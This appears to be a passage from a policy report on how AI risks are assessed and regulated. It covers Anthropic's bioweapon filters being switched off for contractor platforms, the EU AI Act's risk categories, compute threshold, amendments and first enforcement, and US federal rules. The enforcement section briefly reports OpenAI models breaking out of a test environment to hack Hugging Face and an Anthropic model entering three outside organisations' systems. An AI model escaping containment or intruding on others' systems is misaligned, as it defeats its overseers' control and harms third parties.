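It is a clear change from the release of the flattering GPT-4o in April 2025, after which OpenAI promised that bad behaviour could block a release. The sacrifice may have been modest, though, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and customers waited perhaps a month or two for a new model. A harder test would be a fault that took a year to fix while competitors kept releasing products.

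OpenAI also judged its model by its own standards and with its own tests. Nobody outside the company can tell how far short of those standards the model fell, or whether an earlier model with the same results would have passed.

### Users, attackers and institutions

Both biological thresholds describe the user only by type, as someone with a science degree or a team with millions of dollars. Like hacking benchmarks, they leave out how many attackers there are and what defences they face, which quantitative risk models are meant to include. They also leave out whether an attacker could get the same help from a competitor's model. If a government closed the office that monitors outbreaks, or suppliers stopped checking who buys dangerous materials, the risk would rise without moving any model across either threshold.

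The most serious known failure of Anthropic's biological safeguards came from a software setting, not a model's ability. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the failure, which the company disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody was likely to notice. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled kind of attacker.

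Anthropic later had one of its models search every message people sent during the period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, but the February report is less reassuring because Anthropic rated the risk of non-novel weapons as very low while the filters were still off for these contractors. It has since raised that rating to low.

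A capability test could not have found the gap, because the model was working as intended. An analyst might well have found it by drawing a diagram of everyone with access to Claude and asking, for each, who would notice if the filters stopped working. The hospital committee that never heard about missed sepsis cases had a similar problem.

For automated research, the most important omission is how quickly the institutions that are supposed to respond can do so. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report at least every six months, and outside reviewers get 30 days to comment. If the pace of progress really has doubled, six months now bring as much change as a year did before, so a schedule that was adequate in 2025 may now be too slow. Anthropic could publish more often, but courts, regulators and hospitals can't easily work twice as fast.

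## The EU AI Act's risk categories after ChatGPT

Legislators can't work as fast as AI companies, but they can write review dates into a law. The European Union did this in its AI Act, which Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. The act needed major changes even before it passed, because the first draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, and in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people use for many different purposes.

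### Sorting systems by intended purpose

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft followed product safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a lift or a toy is safe before selling it. It categorised each AI system by its *intended purpose*, the use its provider describes in the instructions and advertising. The provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market.

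| Category | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A government scores people's social behaviour and treats them badly because of it | Nobody may sell or use the system |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants; deciding who gets welfare; safety parts of medical devices | The provider must meet a long list of requirements before selling it |
| Transparency only | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with AI |
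| Everything else | Spam filters; video games | No new duties |

Most of the act concerns high-risk systems, the second row. Some are safety parts of products that the EU already regulates. The rest appear in Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records, make human oversight possible and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness.

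The Act's risk categories partly resemble sociotechnical assessment because they depend on a system's purpose. They treat a formula that ranks songs differently from the same formula used to rank welfare applicants. But purpose is only one part of the context of use. Epic's first sepsis alarm had the same purpose at every hospital, yet it worked much better at some than at others.

### One chatbot put to three uses

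Suppose a company sells access to a general chatbot. A shop that uses it to answer questions about opening hours only has to tell customers they are talking to a machine. An employer pastes in 300 job applications and asks for the best ten, which is a high-risk use. A city uses it to score residents on how well they get on with their neighbours, then refuses housing to those with low scores, which is prohibited. The model is the same in all three cases, and its developer may have had none of these uses in mind.

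Classifying the chatbot at the time of sale would therefore cause problems whichever category it was put in. If it counted as transparency-only, an employer who used it for hiring would be relying on a tool that nobody had tested for that purpose. Classifying it as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring would mean that its developer had to meet requirements for recruitment, border control and exam marking before anyone could use it, even for everyday tasks such as finding a recipe.

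The final act mostly handles this by making the employer responsible. An organisation that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties, but the employer knows little about how the model works. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the digital omnibus, specifies the help the original developer must give, including documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The developer does not have to give this help, however, if it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service could be enough, and the employer would still have all of a provider's duties.

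### Rules for the models themselves

Moving responsibility to the employer also does not address dangers already present in the model, such as an ability to help with cyberattacks. National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before ChatGPT. They agreed on their version of the act six days after ChatGPT's release and left most of the details for later. In June 2023, the European Parliament went further and proposed separate duties for the models behind products like ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy resisted such binding rules that autumn, and the compromise of December 2023 has two levels of duties for these models.

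A *general-purpose AI model* can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. Every provider of such a model must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and attack their models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these large-scale risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

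The act presumes that a model belongs to the second group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below this threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

### What training compute measures

Training compute is the total number of calculations a computer performs while training a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text:

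training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the Act's threshold of 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 operations and cross the threshold. The extra text might make the model slightly better, but is unlikely to make it dangerous.

The larger problem is that developers keep getting more ability from each training operation. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^25 operations today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10^24, well below the threshold. Developers can also improve a model with little extra training by training a small model on a stronger one's answers, or by letting a finished model use more computation before it replies. A specialised biology model could also be more dangerous than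 a much larger chatbot.

Training compute also hardly changes when a company adds a filter, cuts the price or gains 100 million users, although each of these affects the risk.

The threshold has practical advantages. A company can estimate the figure before training starts, while the model's abilities are still unknown, and the figure is much harder to dispute than whether a model helps "significantly" with a weapon. The threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford such training. It is a defensible way to choose which models to examine first, provided that someone keeps adjusting it and no one treats a model below it as safe.

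### How the law can change

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list, and change or remove existing ones, without a new law. An addition must fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as something already on the list. The Commission could therefore add a new kind of hiring software, but not a companion chatbot, because companionship isn't one of the areas. Adding the chatbot would take an ordinary amendment by Parliament and the Council. The Commission can adjust the compute threshold in a similar way to the high-risk list. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend that by another three.

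*Article 112* requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether the high-risk list and the list of prohibited practices need changing. A broader evaluation is due by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

| Way of changing the rules or reassessing a system | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Changing the high-risk list (Article 7) | Apparently unused |
| Changing the compute threshold (Article 51) | Apparently unused; still 10^25 |
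| Yearly review of the two lists (Article 112) | Used; report sent in May 2026 |
| Broader evaluation (Article 112) | Not due until August 2028 |
| Ordinary amendment by Parliament and Council | Used once, in July 2026 |
| New assessment after a substantial modification | Not yet in force for high-risk systems |
| Updated risk assessments under the code of practice | In operation for companies that signed |

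The yearly review produced the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). But the only new entries on either list came from the omnibus, which National Law Review calls the act's first substantive amendment. The omnibus banned systems that make sexual images of real people, and Parliament and the Council justified the ban by citing developments since the act passed, including the widespread use of such systems. The ban took effect about eleven months after users began sending Grok large numbers of requests to undress people. This was quick for the EU, partly by luck, because the Commission had proposed the omnibus in November 2025 for other reasons and legislators could add the ban to it. Nudify apps had existed since 2019, so a forward-looking review could have raised the issue before the original act passed.

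The Act's rule on *substantial modification* applies to individual products. A high-risk system needs a new assessment if the provider makes a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications. This approach resembles the change plans that the US Food and Drug Administration approves for medical software, and it has the same weakness, because a change in the patients or staff doesn't trigger a new assessment.

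The omnibus makes this weakness worse for older products. If a company sells one copy of a hiring tool before the high-risk rules begin, it can keep selling the tool afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. A new employer might use it on quite different applicants. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but tools for private employers have no such deadline. The rule also gives companies a reason not to make needed design changes.

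### The code of practice

The most detailed rules on reassessment for models with systemic risk are in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Most leading Western developers signed it, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a company identifies the systemic risks of its model, writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm and builds a risk model from them. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or words, and compares the result with limits it has set, much as Anthropic does with its thresholds. Before releasing the model, it explains why the remaining risk is acceptable in a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such models.

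The company must update the report if that explanation no longer holds. The code's examples include further training or new tools that make the model more capable, a material change in how people use it, a serious incident, and evidence that earlier tests were inaccurate. For a company's most capable models, an update is normally due at least every six months regardless. The code therefore covers changes in ability, use and evidence, more than the compute threshold or the rule on substantial modification covers. Its main examples don't include a fall in price or a weakening of society's defences, though either could make the old estimate wrong.

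The omnibus says such codes have limited legal effect, because signing one doesn't create a presumption that a company obeys the law. Companies can still use the code to show how they comply, and those that don't sign must do so another way. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the updates work, because the full reports go to the AI Office, not the public.

### What applies in December 2026

| Rules | Original start | Position now |
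|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | In force |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content | August 2026 | In force; systems already on sale had until 2 December |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | In force since 2 December 2026 |
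| High-risk uses in Annex III | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The requirements for high-risk systems, the core of the 2021 draft, have been delayed, while the rules that legislators added for general-purpose models already apply. The delay also covers the fundamental rights assessment that a city like Amsterdam would have to make.

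Parliament and the Council blamed late technical standards and late appointments of national authorities, and both problems are real. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission who their contact point for enforcement was, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai.

The standards are difficult to write because the act applies the same words to very different systems. Tamponi and colleagues show this with robustness, which roughly means that a system keeps working when conditions change. A filter that picks videos for children should keep out nearly everything harmful, even if it also blocks many good videos. A shop that wants to catch thieves may accept many false alarms. A tester has to know which mistakes matter and which changes to expect before choosing a test. When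 Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the EU had adopted only one robustness standard, which was very general and covered only neural networks. They propose general standards supplemented by specific ones for each field, plus a shared collection of tests that providers can add to, since a fixed document soon goes out of date.

The postponement gives the standards writers more time, but the hiring tools and welfare models are already in use. Until the new dates, the people these systems affect have to rely on older laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

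### The first enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026, it can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. In September, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

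These powers could give a regulator access to the kind of evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's study. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules, in force since 10 August, on how companies must give access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts to examine it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

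The first real dispute concerns two accidents during testing. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In its first requests to leading developers, the Office asks, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models can't escape.

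It is unclear whether the act covers such accidents, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. Much may depend on whether the models involved were already on the market. The exemption suits products that can hurt people only after they are sold, but an agent with internet access can do damage in the laboratory, before it has any customers or an intended purpose.

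As of 5 December, the European Commission had not opened a formal case. It could do so in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

The AI Office may not have enough people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The omnibus promises the Office "adequate resources" but gives no number. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the act in Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

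### Kaminski's criticism of risk regulation

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski makes a deeper criticism, which more staff would not answer. Her paper *Regulating the Risks of AI* examined the draft act and American proposals in 2023. She argues that lawmakers had settled on *risk regulation*, which mostly tries to reduce harm in advance, without considering what else that choice entails.

Risk regulation usually takes adoption of the technology for granted and tries to fix its faults. It works best on harms that can be counted and tends to overlook other harms and the people who suffer them. It can make a political decision look technical. It also rarely compensates anyone, whereas in a lawsuit the victim can win damages and the company can learn what its mistake cost.

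Several of her points fit cases in this report. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to scoring every welfare applicant, but the act would impose requirements for data quality and human oversight. Loneliness among chatbot users is much harder to measure than missed sepsis cases. The acceptable risk of catastrophe is a political question, but under the code of practice each company proposes its own answer.

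The act also leaves much of the assessment to the companies it regulates. Among the high-risk uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside body that checks compliance, so a company selling hiring software checks its own compliance. A provider can even decide that its system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. The provider must record its reasons and register the system, but the omnibus reduced the information it has to register.

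Kaminski's first point fits the final act less well, because the act bans some uses outright and legislators have since added to the bans. There is also a good case for acting in advance. A rejected job applicant may never find out that software ranked the applications, let alone prove that it made a mistake. Damages are little use after a catastrophe, and the company responsible may not be able to pay them. Risk regulation and lawsuits can also support each other, since a record of what a company knew before release is useful evidence in court. Her criticism is therefore a stronger argument for adding compensation and outside checks than for giving up risk regulation.

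### American guidance on particular uses

The US government's rules for its own use of AI classify AI by how it is used. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued them in 2024 under President Biden, and replaced them in April 2025 under President Trump with a version that kept much of the structure. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

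Under these rules, an agency that uses a chatbot to draft its newsletter has few requirements to meet. If it uses the same chatbot to recommend who should lose disability payments, it must test the system for that purpose, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train staff, provide human oversight, consult users and the public, and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the chatbot for that purpose unless a senior official grants a waiver.

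The EU also looks at uses, but it puts most of the duties on the provider, who has to anticipate the setting. An American agency can study its own staff and applicants and notice when either changes, so its assessment is closer to what the hospitals needed for their sepsis alarms. But agencies largely assess themselves, as Amsterdam did, and the American rules don't bind private employers, landlords or hospitals. An administration can also rewrite those rules without Congress, so it can update or weaken them faster than the EU can change the AI Act.

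An assessment of one agency's chatbot also cannot cover what other people do with the same model. Testing the chatbot on disability claims would not show whether the model can break into Hugging Face. Finding that out requires examining the model itself, a job the EU has given to its AI Office.
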